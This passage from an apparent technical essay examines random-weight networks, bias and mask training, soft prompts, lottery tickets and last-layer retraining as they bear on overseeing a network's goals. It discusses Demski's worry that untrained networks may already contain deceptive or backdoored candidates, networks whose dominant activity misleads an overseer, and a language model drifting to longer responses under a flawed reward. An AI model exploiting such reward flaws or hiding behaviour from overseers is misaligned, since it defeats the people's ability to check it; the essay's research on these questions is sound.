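A network can also learn by training only its biases, with all of its weights frozen, including those of the readout. In the two-unit network, we can add trainable biases b₁ and b₂, so that the units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + b₁) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + b₂), and keep the readout fixed at weights (1, 1) and bias −1.

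| b₁ | b₂ | The network outputs yes when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the inputs are equal |
| 0 | −3 | both inputs are 1 |
| −3 | 0 | both inputs are −1 |
| 2 | −3 | at least one input is 1 |

A bias of −3 switches a unit off, because the rest of its input never exceeds 2. However, no choice of b₁ and b₂ makes this network detect inequality. Each unit's activation is flat and then rises in a straight line, and the readout adds the two activations with positive weights. The output for a sum of 0 therefore can't be higher than the average of the outputs for sums of 2 and −2. Detecting inequality would require a positive output for a sum of 0 and negative outputs for sums of 2 and −2. A wide random layer doesn't have this problem, since some of its units will have negative readout weights.

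Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved that a wide enough single random layer of ReLU units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs when only its biases are adjusted. The input and output weights are drawn uniformly from a fixed interval and never change. For any positive error ε and failure probability δ, there is a width at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, some choice of biases brings the network within ε of the function at every input in the set.

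The proof starts from a small, ordinary network that already approximates the function. A sufficiently wide random layer almost certainly contains a close match for every unit of the small network. The proof sets the biases of the matching units to the small network's values and all other biases so low that their units never become active, which amounts to selecting a subnetwork with a mask.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this proof requires extremely large widths. Suppose each unit has 784 inputs and 10 outputs, as for a small image with ten possible labels, and each weight must match to within a tenth of the largest permitted weight. The chance that a random unit matches on all 794 weights is then 1 in 10⁷⁹⁴. The theorem shows that training biases can be enough in principle, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the width needed in practice.

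In practice the requirements were much lower. Williams and colleagues drew one set of random weights for a layer of 32,000 units and used it for seven image classification tasks, including handwritten digits, items of clothing and characters from several scripts. They trained a separate set of 32,000 biases for each task. On every task except one set of Japanese characters, the resulting networks were about as accurate as fully trained networks of the same size, which had about 25 million trainable weights. All seven networks shared the same readout weights, so an overseer comparing those weights could not have told which task a network had learned.

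The trained biases silenced many units, as in the proof. Williams and colleagues trained a separate network of 10,000 units on digits. When they ignored the units whose activations barely varied, about 6,200 units remained and accuracy fell by only about 1 percentage point.

Biases can also change how a recurrent network behaves over time. Suppose the state follows r(t+1) = φ(W r(t) + b), where φ is the activation function. A small change v in the state becomes, one step later,

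D W v

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of φ at each unit's current input. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. The biases influence which units are active, so they can alter D W while leaving W as it was. When Williams and colleagues trained biases to make a network produce a cosine wave, the eigenvalues of W remained those of a random matrix, but D W acquired pairs of large complex eigenvalues, which produce oscillations.

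The frozen weights still limit what bias training can do. On a harder oscillation, the van der Pol oscillator, bias training failed if the random recurrent weights were too small on average. Fully trained networks with the same number of trainable parameters were not sensitive to the initial size of the weights, because training could make the weights larger.

### Writing the task into the prompt

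The learned part can even lie outside the weights. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors placed in front of a transformer's embedded input. These vectors can take any values, unlike those in an ordinary prompt, which must be embeddings of actual tokens. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proved that a suitable soft prompt can make a transformer whose weights are all random approximate a wide range of functions.

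Their transformer has only an embedding, one single-head attention layer and an output layer, with no MLP. All of its weights are drawn from normal distributions. The theorem also assumes that the function is reasonably smooth, the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded, smooth surface, and any noise in the examples is bounded and averages zero.

The proof is constructive, and it works because attention resembles an old statistical method. Suppose we have n examples of a function, with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts the output for a new input x by averaging the known outputs, giving more weight to examples near x:

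f(x) ≈ Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) yᵢ / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)

where h determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Attention also takes a weighted average, and its weights are exponentials of scores divided by their sum. To make the two match, expand the exponent:

−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h² = −‖x‖²/2h² + x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h²

The first term on the right is the same for every example, so it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The other two terms are linear in x, as is the attention score between the new input and a prompt vector pᵢ. The score is also linear in pᵢ, so making it equal the sum of those two terms for every x only requires solving linear equations for pᵢ.

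If x has d coordinates, matching their coefficients takes d equations and matching the constant term takes one more. A final equation makes the information pᵢ passes on equal yᵢ, apart from a constant that cancels the output layer's bias. For inputs with 3 coordinates and a transformer of width 256, this gives 5 equations in 256 unknowns, which have a solution with probability one when the weights are random. The new input also attends to itself, which the estimator doesn't include. Hsu and Lai make that contribution negligible by adding a large constant to all the prompt's scores.

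Each vector in this prompt encodes one example of the function. The prompt depends on the random weights, so it would not work in another random transformer, but the weights contain no information about the function. Replacing every yᵢ with −yᵢ and solving the equations again negates the function without changing the weights.

The prompt can become very long. If the function's output changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs, and the inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface, the guaranteed squared error shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of prompt vectors. On a 20-dimensional surface it shrinks roughly like n^(−1/11), so halving it takes about 2,000 times as many prompt vectors.

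Training can also fail to find a suitable prompt even when one exists. The constructed prompts performed almost exactly like the Nadaraya–Watson estimator on a test function defined on a sphere. Hsu and Lai then tried to find prompts by gradient descent. This worked well when only the attention weights were random, but learned nothing useful when the embedding and output layer were random too. They attribute this failure to the enormous attention scores that the random weights produced.

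Turnbull and Simon's networks also took their task from examples in the input, but they needed a trained readout to infer it. Hsu and Lai's transformer has no trained weights, because whoever computes the prompt fits it to the network.

In all of these experiments, the location of the learned content depended on which parameters could change. It was in the readout of a reservoir, at both ends of Zhong and Andreas's transformers, in the biases of Williams and colleagues' networks, and in Hsu and Lai's prompt. Whether Premise 4 is true therefore depends on the training procedure, and a developer can make it true by freezing everything before the readout. The claim that the trained part is known holds up better than the claim that it is near the output, since developers generally know which parameters they allowed to change, although in ordinary training all of them change.

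### A readout inside a feedback loop

Training only the readout may still affect the network beyond the output layer. When a reservoir's output feeds back into it, as in Jaeger's variant of the echo state network, the trained weights become part of the recurrent matrix. With a single output, readout weights w_out and fixed feedback weights w_fb, this feedback changes the effective recurrent matrix from W to W + w_fb w_outᵀ and leaves the nonlinearity the same. For a reservoir of 1,000 units, the added matrix has a million entries, all determined by the 1,000 trained readout weights and the 1,000 fixed feedback weights.

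A single unit shows how much this can matter. Suppose its recurrent weight is 0.5 and its feedback weight is 1. Without feedback or input, it follows x(t+1) = tanh(0.5x(t)), so its activity dies away and its memory fades. If training sets the readout weight to 1.5, the effective recurrent weight becomes 2. The unit then acts as a switch, settling at about 0.96 or −0.96 and staying there, like the earlier example of a unit that never forgets its starting state. If training sets the readout weight to −2.5, the effective weight becomes −2 and the unit oscillates, flipping between those two values at every step.

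With many units, the readout can't produce every possible recurrent matrix, because each column of the added matrix is a multiple of w_fb. But it can still change the network's dynamics a great deal. If the units were linear and the weights W and w_fb were random, a standard result in control theory implies that w_out could be chosen to give the combined matrix any set of eigenvalues, as long as complex ones come in conjugate pairs. The eigenvalues of a linear network determine whether its activity grows, fades or oscillates, and how quickly.

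Ehlers, Nurdin and Soh (2023), in *Improving the Performance of Echo State Networks Through State Feedback*, used this effect deliberately. Besides the readout, they trained a set of weights that feed a weighted sum of the reservoir's activity back into its input. They proved that for almost every reservoir and set of training data, some choice of these weights lowers the training error. On three test tasks, feedback reduced the average error by 30 to 60 percent, which was at least as good as doubling the number of units. They had to restrict the feedback weights during training because feedback that is too strong can destroy the echo state property.

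Qian and Fiete (2024), in *Fundamental performance bounds on time-series generation using reservoir computing*, studied the case where only the readout is trained and its output feeds back into the reservoir. Their reservoirs had 1,000 units and behaved chaotically without this feedback. Training the readout could make such a reservoir produce a steady sine wave, replacing the chaos with a stable rhythm throughout the network.

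This failed when the wave was too weak for its frequency. The output matched the target during training but drifted away once the readout weights stopped changing. Qian and Fiete's explanation is that a strong wave keeps pushing the units towards −1 or 1, where tanh is nearly flat and small disturbances shrink, while a weak wave leaves them near zero, where disturbances grow. This limit on wave strength was the same for all three training methods they tried. A readout can therefore fit its training data closely and still behave differently when it runs on its own output.

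A loop can arise without special feedback connections. To forecast several steps ahead, people often feed each of an echo state network's predictions back in as the next input, which *Robust Optimization and Validation of Echo State Networks for learning chaotic dynamics* (2021) calls a closed loop. The input weights then replace w_fb in the effective recurrent matrix.

### When the readout shapes the rest of the network

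A readout can also influence the rest of the network without being trained itself. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks on tasks from neuroscience and varied the initial size of the readout weights. They write the output as

z = ρ ‖w_out‖ ‖x‖

where ‖w_out‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the readout and activity vectors, and ρ measures how well their directions match. The task fixes the size of z. Training with noise also prevents ‖x‖ from becoming very small, since a network with weak activity would not be robust. If the readout weights are large, ρ must then be small. If they are small, ρ must be large.

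Schuessler and colleagues trained networks to produce a clockwise or an anticlockwise rotation, depending on an initial signal. For this comparison, they trained only the recurrent weights and left the readout weights at their random values. When the readout weights were small, the two largest principal components of the activity were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is perfect), which they call aligned. When the readout weights were large, which they call oblique, the two largest components captured almost none of the output (R² = 0.005), and a good reconstruction needed eight.

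In the oblique network, the main patterns of activity rotated in the same direction for both signals, although the outputs rotated in opposite directions. Much weaker activity, amplified by the large readout weights, carried the information about which way to turn. An overseer who studied the main patterns could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion. Oblique networks also differed more from one another than aligned ones did, even though they performed the same tasks. According to Schuessler and colleagues, oblique networks may be common because the usual default settings in machine learning software start with large readout weights.

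The two kinds of network also reacted differently when Schuessler and colleagues briefly pushed their activity along the direction of the readout weights. The push had a lasting effect on the aligned network's rotation. The oblique network's output jumped much further at first but then returned to its original course. Pushing along the largest principal components permanently shifted the rhythm of both networks. The activity that most directly produces an output therefore doesn't always control what the network does next.

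Recordings from monkeys suggest that brains can differ in a similar way. When monkeys turned a pedal by hand, the main activity in their motor cortex was only weakly related to the movement. It was more closely related to the output when monkeys moved a cursor through a brain implant. In those experiments, the researchers had usually chosen readout weights that matched the main activity. The differences were smaller than in the simulated networks.

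### Loops that run through the world

Any agent whose outputs change its later inputs is part of a feedback loop, even if its network has no internal feedback. When a CoinRun agent moves right, it sees a different part of the level, which changes its feature activations. Changing its readout would therefore change both how the agent responds to its features and which features become active later in the game.

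The outside part of the loop also helps to determine what an agent pursues. Suppose an agent measures e, the difference between a room's temperature and 20 degrees. Its readout has a single weight w and changes the temperature by w·e at each step, so

e(t+1) = e(t) + w e(t) = (1 + w) e(t)

At every step, the difference halves if w = −0.5, so the room approaches 20 degrees, and grows by half if w = 0.5. If someone connects the heating controls backwards, every change has the opposite sign. The equation becomes e(t+1) = (1 − w) e(t), and the agent with w = −0.5 drives the room away from 20 degrees. Its readout and features have not changed, so an overseer who wants to know which temperature it will bring about also has to find out how the heating is connected.

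## Whether an untrained network already contains a goal

Premise 3 of the argument about oversight is that goals are learned. If a random network already contained a goal, an overseer who examined only what training changed could miss it. Researchers have found accurate image classifiers inside networks with untrained weights, and some writers on AI alignment have wondered whether such networks also contain undesirable agents.

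### Lottery tickets

In 2018, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a random network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same random weights. To find such a "winning ticket", they trained the full network, removed some of the smallest weights, reset the others to their original random values, and repeated the process. According to the review *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a ticket with only 3.6 percent of the weights learned to recognise handwritten digits almost as well as the full network.

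These tickets still need training, but under the strong version of the hypothesis, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well with its weights unchanged. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched for such a subnetwork by giving every connection a score. The network uses only the highest-scoring connections in each layer, and training adjusts the scores but never the weights. If a switched-off connection would have pushed the next unit in a direction that reduces the loss, its score rises, so it can be switched back on. The result is a mask, a list of which connections are on.

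They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with standard designs for image recognition networks.

| Network | Connections in use | What training adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | Weights | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million of 69 million | Mask only | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | Weights | 78.1% |

The masked network matched a trained network of about the same size, even though all its weights, including those in the readout, kept their random values. It did not match its own fully trained version. All the weights in a layer had the same magnitude, and only their signs were random. When the weights were drawn from a bell curve instead, accuracy fell to 68 percent.

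Masks also work for language. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built all the layers of a translation model from one set of random weights, with a different mask for each layer. With a pretrained embedding, the model reached 98 percent of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark and 92 percent of a larger one's on another. Mathematicians have since proved the strong lottery ticket hypothesis for several kinds of network, including transformers (*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, 2025). *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of strong tickets as settled and focuses on how to find them efficiently.

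### Demski's worry about the starting point

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that random networks already contain deceptive agents. He was responding to a type of safety argument that resembles mathematical induction. It starts from the claim that an untrained network isn't deceptive, then tries to show that each training step keeps it that way. Demski doubted that the starting claim can be assumed.

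Suppose a developer trains a network with an ordinary procedure, T. Someone else could design a procedure, T′, that produces nearly the same behaviour on T's examples but harmful behaviour on certain other inputs. People do this when they plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. If training only selects among candidates that were in the network from the start, the candidate that T′ would select must already be there. It fits T's examples about as well as a harmless candidate does, so nothing in T rules it out.

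Demski first saw this as an objection to one version of the hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure that it was silly. In the comments, one reader suggested that harmless candidates might greatly outnumber harmful ones, and that T′ might create the harmful behaviour instead of selecting it. Perhaps someone could brainwash you into committing murder when you hear a codeword, but that doesn't make you a murderer now. Demski agreed that this would ease the worry under the original hypothesis, in which tickets still need training. Another commenter thought that deception would help a network only once it was fairly good at it, so training would be unlikely to reinforce the first traces of it.

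The worry also assumes that training works by selecting tickets, which their existence alone doesn't establish. Frankle and Carbin had conjectured that it does, but had not tested this. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* considers the evidence for the conjecture inadequate and describes a test that Daniel Filan suggested. If pruning a trained network and searching for a mask without training the weights produced almost identical subnetworks, that would be strong evidence that training selects tickets.

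### Wentworth's correction

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks ready-made subnetworks are the wrong candidates, because choosing what to prune is a powerful form of optimisation that changes what the remaining units do. In a comment quoted in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, he wrote that "the subcircuit only detects dogs once the other stuff is disconnected." Until then, its units don't respond to dogs, so nothing in ordinary training would favour strengthening them.

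Adding two units to the earlier two-unit network shows how switching off connections can create a function. The four frozen units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The readout has a weight of 1 on each unit and a bias of −1, and a mask can switch off any of its connections.

| Readout connections left on | Output for equal inputs | Output for unequal inputs |
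|---|---|---|
| All four | Yes | Yes |
| First two | Yes | No |
| Last two | No | Yes |

The full network says yes to everything. It contains a detector of equality and a detector of inequality in exactly the same sense, and it behaves like neither until someone chooses a mask. (The hidden units here do already respond to useful patterns. In Ramanujan and colleagues' networks, the mask also cuts connections into the hidden units, which changes what those units respond to.)

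Wentworth proposed that the real candidates are the functions a network can reach through small changes to all its weights. Write θ₀ for the initial weights and Δ for the change that training makes. If Δ is small, the output for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δ·∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how quickly the output changes as each weight changes. The functions on the right-hand side, for all possible Δ, make up what Wentworth calls the parameter tangent space. In his picture, the random starting weights fix this space, training discards every candidate that doesn't fit the data, and the network ends up at one of the others more or less at random.

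The formula describes a random feature model. The entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) are fixed features of x, and Δ is a trained readout on them, with one number for every weight in the network. The readout is therefore as large as the network and spread through all its layers. The space also contains the opposite of every change in it, including any that makes a network more deceptive, because replacing Δ with −Δ reverses the change in the output.

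Demski's worry applies better to this version, since a harmful candidate that fits the data could be in the tangent space from the beginning. But we can infer little about the risk from its presence there, because the risk depends on how many of the fitting candidates are harmful and how easily training reaches them. Neither Demski nor Wentworth calculated these.

The tangent-space approximation may also be wrong for real networks. Vanessa Kosoy suggested testing this by finding the best point in the tangent space directly and checking whether it performs as well as an ordinarily trained network. In later comments on *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, one reader doubted that the approximation holds for recent language models, and another cited evidence that it does substantially worse than ordinary training even in plain MLPs. Where the approximation fails, training reaches functions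 outside the set that the starting weights made available.

### How much information a mask holds

A network with n connections has 2ⁿ possible masks, so a mask can hold up to n bits of information. Keeping 30 percent of the connections in each layer limits the choice somewhat. The number of bits is then about

n × (−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7) ≈ 0.88n

The mask over the Wide ResNet-50's 69 million connections can hold about 61 million bits, or 2.8 bits for every weight in the trained ResNet-34 that the masked network matched. Zhong and Andreas's fully trained transformers memorised a similar amount, 2.88 bits per weight. Transformers and image networks may differ in how much they can store per weight, but the mask has room for roughly as much information as training could have put into the smaller network's weights.

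A library that holds every possible book of a certain length contains an accurate biography of you, along with a huge number of inaccurate ones. To request the accurate one, you need a catalogue number that distinguishes it from every other book. If catalogue numbers use the same characters as the books, they have to be about as long as the books. Finding the right number is therefore as hard as writing the biography without the library.

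The same reasoning applies to a random network. Let G be the task or goal, W the random weights and M the mask, and let I stand for the amount of information, in bits, that one thing gives about another. Then

I(G; W, M) = I(G; W) + I(G; M | W)

The first term on the right is zero because the weights were drawn independently of the goal. All the information about the goal therefore comes from the choice of mask, and it can't exceed n bits. As with a readout, the mask may be meaningless to someone who doesn't have the weights.

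*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) shows how a mask can reproduce a trained network weight by weight. For each weight, the mask selects a subset from a list of random numbers so that the subset's sum is close to the weight. A list of 21 numbers has about two million subsets, which is usually enough to get within 0.01. Pensia and colleagues did this for all 397,000 weights of a trained network that recognises handwritten digits, and the copy kept the original's accuracy of 97.19 percent. But specifying a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes only about 6.6 bits, while choosing a subset of 21 numbers takes 21 bits, about three times as many.

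They also proved that, with high probability, one random network contains close approximations to every network of a given depth and width whose weights aren't too large. The random network needs only twice the depth and a logarithmic factor more width. It therefore contains both a good classifier and one that gets every answer wrong.

A second theorem limits how much the random weights can help. At a precision of ε, there are roughly (1/ε) to the power d² distinguishable linear functions that turn d numbers into d numbers without increasing the length of any input vector. Each mask produces a network that can be close to only one of these functions. For the random network to have at least an even chance of containing any given function, the 2ⁿ masks must cover about half of them on average, so n must be at least on the order of d² log(1/ε). This holds for any distribution of the random weights.

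Experiments fit this account. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results with 30 to 70 percent of the connections on, the range with the most possible masks. The outputs were random when nearly all the connections were on. Widening the random network while keeping the number of active connections fixed also improved accuracy, presumably because there were more masks to choose from. They also cite networks by Gaier and Ha in which every connection has the same weight. These networks reached about 92 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, so the pattern of connections alone can encode a solution.

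### Many tasks in one random network

Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020, *Supermasks in Superposition*) used a single random network for 2,500 tasks by learning a separate mask for each. Each task was to recognise digits whose pixels had been scrambled in a different way. They also divided ImageNet into 100 tasks. The masks reached an average accuracy of 88.7 percent and took up about 101 megabytes in total, while 100 separately trained networks reached 92.6 percent and took up about 10,200 megabytes. Only the masks differed between tasks, just as only the biases did for Williams and colleagues.

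*Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a test of goals. It trained agents on a series of tasks that could differ in their rewards as well as their environments. The weights were random and stayed fixed, while reinforcement learning adjusted a new mask for each task. Whatever made an agent seek different rewards in different tasks was therefore in its masks or its input. Combining old masks with a new one also let agents solve tasks whose rewards were too rare for them to learn from scratch. The masks therefore stored reusable abilities as well as goals, so an overseer could not assume that a mask held only the goal and that all the ability was in the random weights.

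### What would count as a goal before training

An untrained network would contain a goal in a stronger sense if it steered towards the same outcome across many situations before anyone selected a mask or changed a weight. It would also be significant if a very short instruction, such as switching off a handful of connections, produced complex goal-directed behaviour, because the network would be supplying information that the instruction was too short to hold. Either result would need to hold across many random networks, since searching for one network that shows it is itself a way of selecting a goal.

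*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applies a similar test to pretrained models. It counts an ability as already present if adding the same vector for every input brings the ability out on inputs not used in training. Many abilities pass, which is consistent with the disputed finding of *Neural Thickets* (2026) that experts at particular tasks are common near the weights of large pretrained models. But pretraining had already put a great deal of information into those models.

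None of the experiments with random networks found an untrained network that pursued a goal in this stronger sense. Each one used data or rewards from the task to optimise a large mask. Premise 3 therefore still holds for networks with purely random weights. It does not hold for every system that learns, since a fruit fly is averse to shocks before it learns anything, although evolution selected the circuits responsible.

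The starting network may still influence which goal training produces when several fit the data equally well, as in CoinRun. Researchers could measure this by training many networks from different random initial weights on the same ambiguous data and counting how often each goal appears. If the networks consistently learned the same goal, that would suggest the design, the data or the training method favors it. Differences between networks would show how much the goal depends on the initial weights or other chance events in training.

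## Retraining only the last layer of a trained network

Premise 5 of the argument about oversight is that large trained networks are similar enough to random networks with a trained readout that the same reasoning applies. If so, we should be able to correct a network that relies on the wrong thing by changing only its last layer. Researchers have tried this on classifiers that rely on spurious correlations, patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with why it is right.

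### Birds and backgrounds

The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. A network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The background matches the bird in 95 percent of the 4,795 training images. The matching images form two groups of 3,498 and 1,057, while the two mismatched groups have only 184 and 56. A network can therefore do well in training by relying mostly on the background. To detect this, researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy the network gets on any of the four groups.

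Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that an ordinary bird classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent. When they replaced the image backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, close to the 95.5 percent of a network trained only on birds against grey. The classifier could recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on its predictions.

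The network's output for a whole picture was also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose one feature is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. With readout weights of 1 on the bird feature and 2 on the background feature, a waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Swapping the weights without changing the features gives 2 − 1 = 1, which is correct.

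Kirichenko and colleagues made this kind of repair on real networks. They discarded the last layer, froze the rest, and fitted a new last layer to held-out data in which every group was equally common. The table shows the results on Waterbirds and three other datasets. The task in CelebA is to judge whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond, in MultiNLI whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and in CivilComments whether an online comment is toxic.

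| Dataset | Accidental cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the accidental cue helps. The repair was much less complete on the two text datasets than on the images.

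On Waterbirds, the new last layer needed only about 500 images, although it had 2,048 input features. With so few examples, a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero helped. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7 percent. Retraining more layers on the same images did no better than retraining only the last one. Retraining every layer from scratch gave only 35.6 percent, mostly because a network that starts from random weights can learn little from 500 images. Fine-tuning a whole pretrained network on the same images gave 89.3 percent.

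### Where the useful features came from

Before this work, researchers had usually tried to reduce a network's reliance on spurious correlations by training the whole network differently. One of the best methods, group DRO, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) compared group DRO with ordinary training on Waterbirds and then retrained the last layer of both networks.

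| Training method | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Nearly all of group DRO's advantage had come from better weights in the last layer. The same was true of the other methods and datasets tested. After last-layer retraining, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points.

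These results support the idea that the readout controls which cue a network follows. They don't support premise 1, that an untrained part supplies the ability, because the frozen layers had learned a great deal. Most of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet before training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues found that an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2 percent with a new last layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues skipped the pretraining, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9 percent to only 53.9 percent. On CelebA, which has far more images, it raised the accuracy of a network without pretraining from 39.8 to 85.0 percent, so there the training data alone was enough to produce good features.

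Retraining the last layer also leaves the accidental cue inside the network. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. Multiplying certain entries gave the correct label, and multiplying a smaller set of other entries usually gave the same answer. The hidden units split into two groups, one for each product, and the units for the accidental product remained even after the network learned the intended one. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by shrinking the weights on the accidental units. Since the units themselves were still there, a different last layer could have made the network rely on the accidental product again.

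### When the features are inadequate

A new readout can only use distinctions that the features already encode. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the label. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it entirely and had zero accuracy on the worst group. Retraining the last layer still recovered high accuracy if the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks.

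Some of that recovery would have happened anyway. Control networks were trained only on the top digits and then given a new last layer fitted to the bottom halves. They scored about 92 percent on digits and on clothing, and 61 percent on cars and trucks. The networks trained on whole images did clearly better than the controls only on digits, where they scored 99 percent. A good score on clothing after retraining was therefore no evidence that a network had learned anything about clothes, because features learned from handwritten digits worked on clothes too.

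In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) trained a network on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car, truck, cat or dog. The label depended on the photograph, but one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. The network learned to use the digit to rule out two of the labels and the photograph to choose between the other two. When Du then paired digits and photographs freely, the network labeled 99 percent of the dogs shown with the digit previously paired with cats as cats.

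| Network | Exact label | Vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the digits | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| Same network, last layer retrained | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

Retraining closed only about half of the gap, probably because the network never had to tell a car from a truck, or a cat from a dog. The digit always indicated which it was, so the network only had to tell vehicles from animals. A classifier that did that perfectly and then guessed within each group would get half of the exact labels right, which is very close to the network's original score. Du's images are artificial, and correlations this strict may be rare in practice, but CoinRun had one, since the coin was always next to the wall at the end of a training level.

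An imperfect cue can also cause trouble if the intended cue is noisier. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed this mathematically. Suppose each cue gives an independent, noisy estimate of the label, with noise variance σ_c² for the intended cue and σ_s² for the accidental one. The most accurate combination puts a weight of

α = σ_s² / (σ_c² + σ_s²)

on the intended cue and 1 − α on the accidental cue. Now suppose the network has only one feature, and training has turned it into this mixture. In new data where the accidental cue is pure noise, a new readout can only scale the mixture up or down. Scaling it by 1/α restores the intended cue to full strength but multiplies the accidental cue's noise by

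(1 − α)/α = σ_c² / σ_s²

This factor is 1/9, and does little harm, if the accidental cue has nine times the noise variance of the intended one, but it is 9 if the ratio is reversed. Ye and colleagues prove related bounds for two-layer linear networks with many features. When the intended cue is less noisy, the error after retraining eventually falls to less than twice the best possible error. When it is noisier, there is no such guarantee, and the error can be many times the best possible.

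Their experiments compared last-layer retraining on pretrained networks with and without first training those networks on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 percentage points when the labels were correct, but reduced it by 5.5 points when 10 percent of the labels were wrong, so training on the wrong labels had made the features worse. It already reduced accuracy with 6 percent of the labels wrong, just above the 5 percent of images with mismatched backgrounds. The intended cue was still present in these networks, though weaker, since retraining the last layer still gave 87.6 percent accuracy in the worst case. Freezing a quarter of the pretrained features and training the rest raised this to 92.4 percent.

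### Knowing what to balance

The repair also depends on how well balanced the held-out data is. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated earlier reports that retraining works even when the held-out data is as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the balance of both sets on all four datasets in the first table. Retraining helped when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and gave little or no benefit when it wasn't. Hill and colleagues argue that methods that appear to work without group information balance the data indirectly. One such method gives extra weight to examples that the original network got wrong, which can work only if the held-out data contains some mismatched examples.

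A more recent approach changes the scale of the features instead. Penalties on large readout weights favour features that vary a lot, because a small weight on such a feature has a large effect. This is why the wall received more weight than the coin in the earlier CoinRun example. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) removed this preference by whitening the features, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. On Waterbirds, this improved worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points without any information about backgrounds. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference, possibly because negation words aren't an especially simple cue and are sometimes relevant. Whitening assumes that the cues with the most variance are the accidental ones. It also couldn't have separated the coin from the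 wall, because two features that always occur together vary along only one direction.

### Reward models

Reward models bear more directly on goals than image classifiers do. A reward model, usually trained on human judgements of which response is better, scores a language model's responses during reinforcement learning. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025), these models often rely on accidental cues such as a response's length or its agreement with the user.

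In a very simple reward model, this kind of fault can be visible in the weights. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a reward computed from a response's length and topic. Its weights stayed fixed while a language model trained on it. The weights on length and length squared were both positive, and the language model's responses grew longer and moved away from the lengths of the human examples. Anyone reading the weights could have seen this risk in advance because the features had names, unlike those of a reward model built from a large language model.

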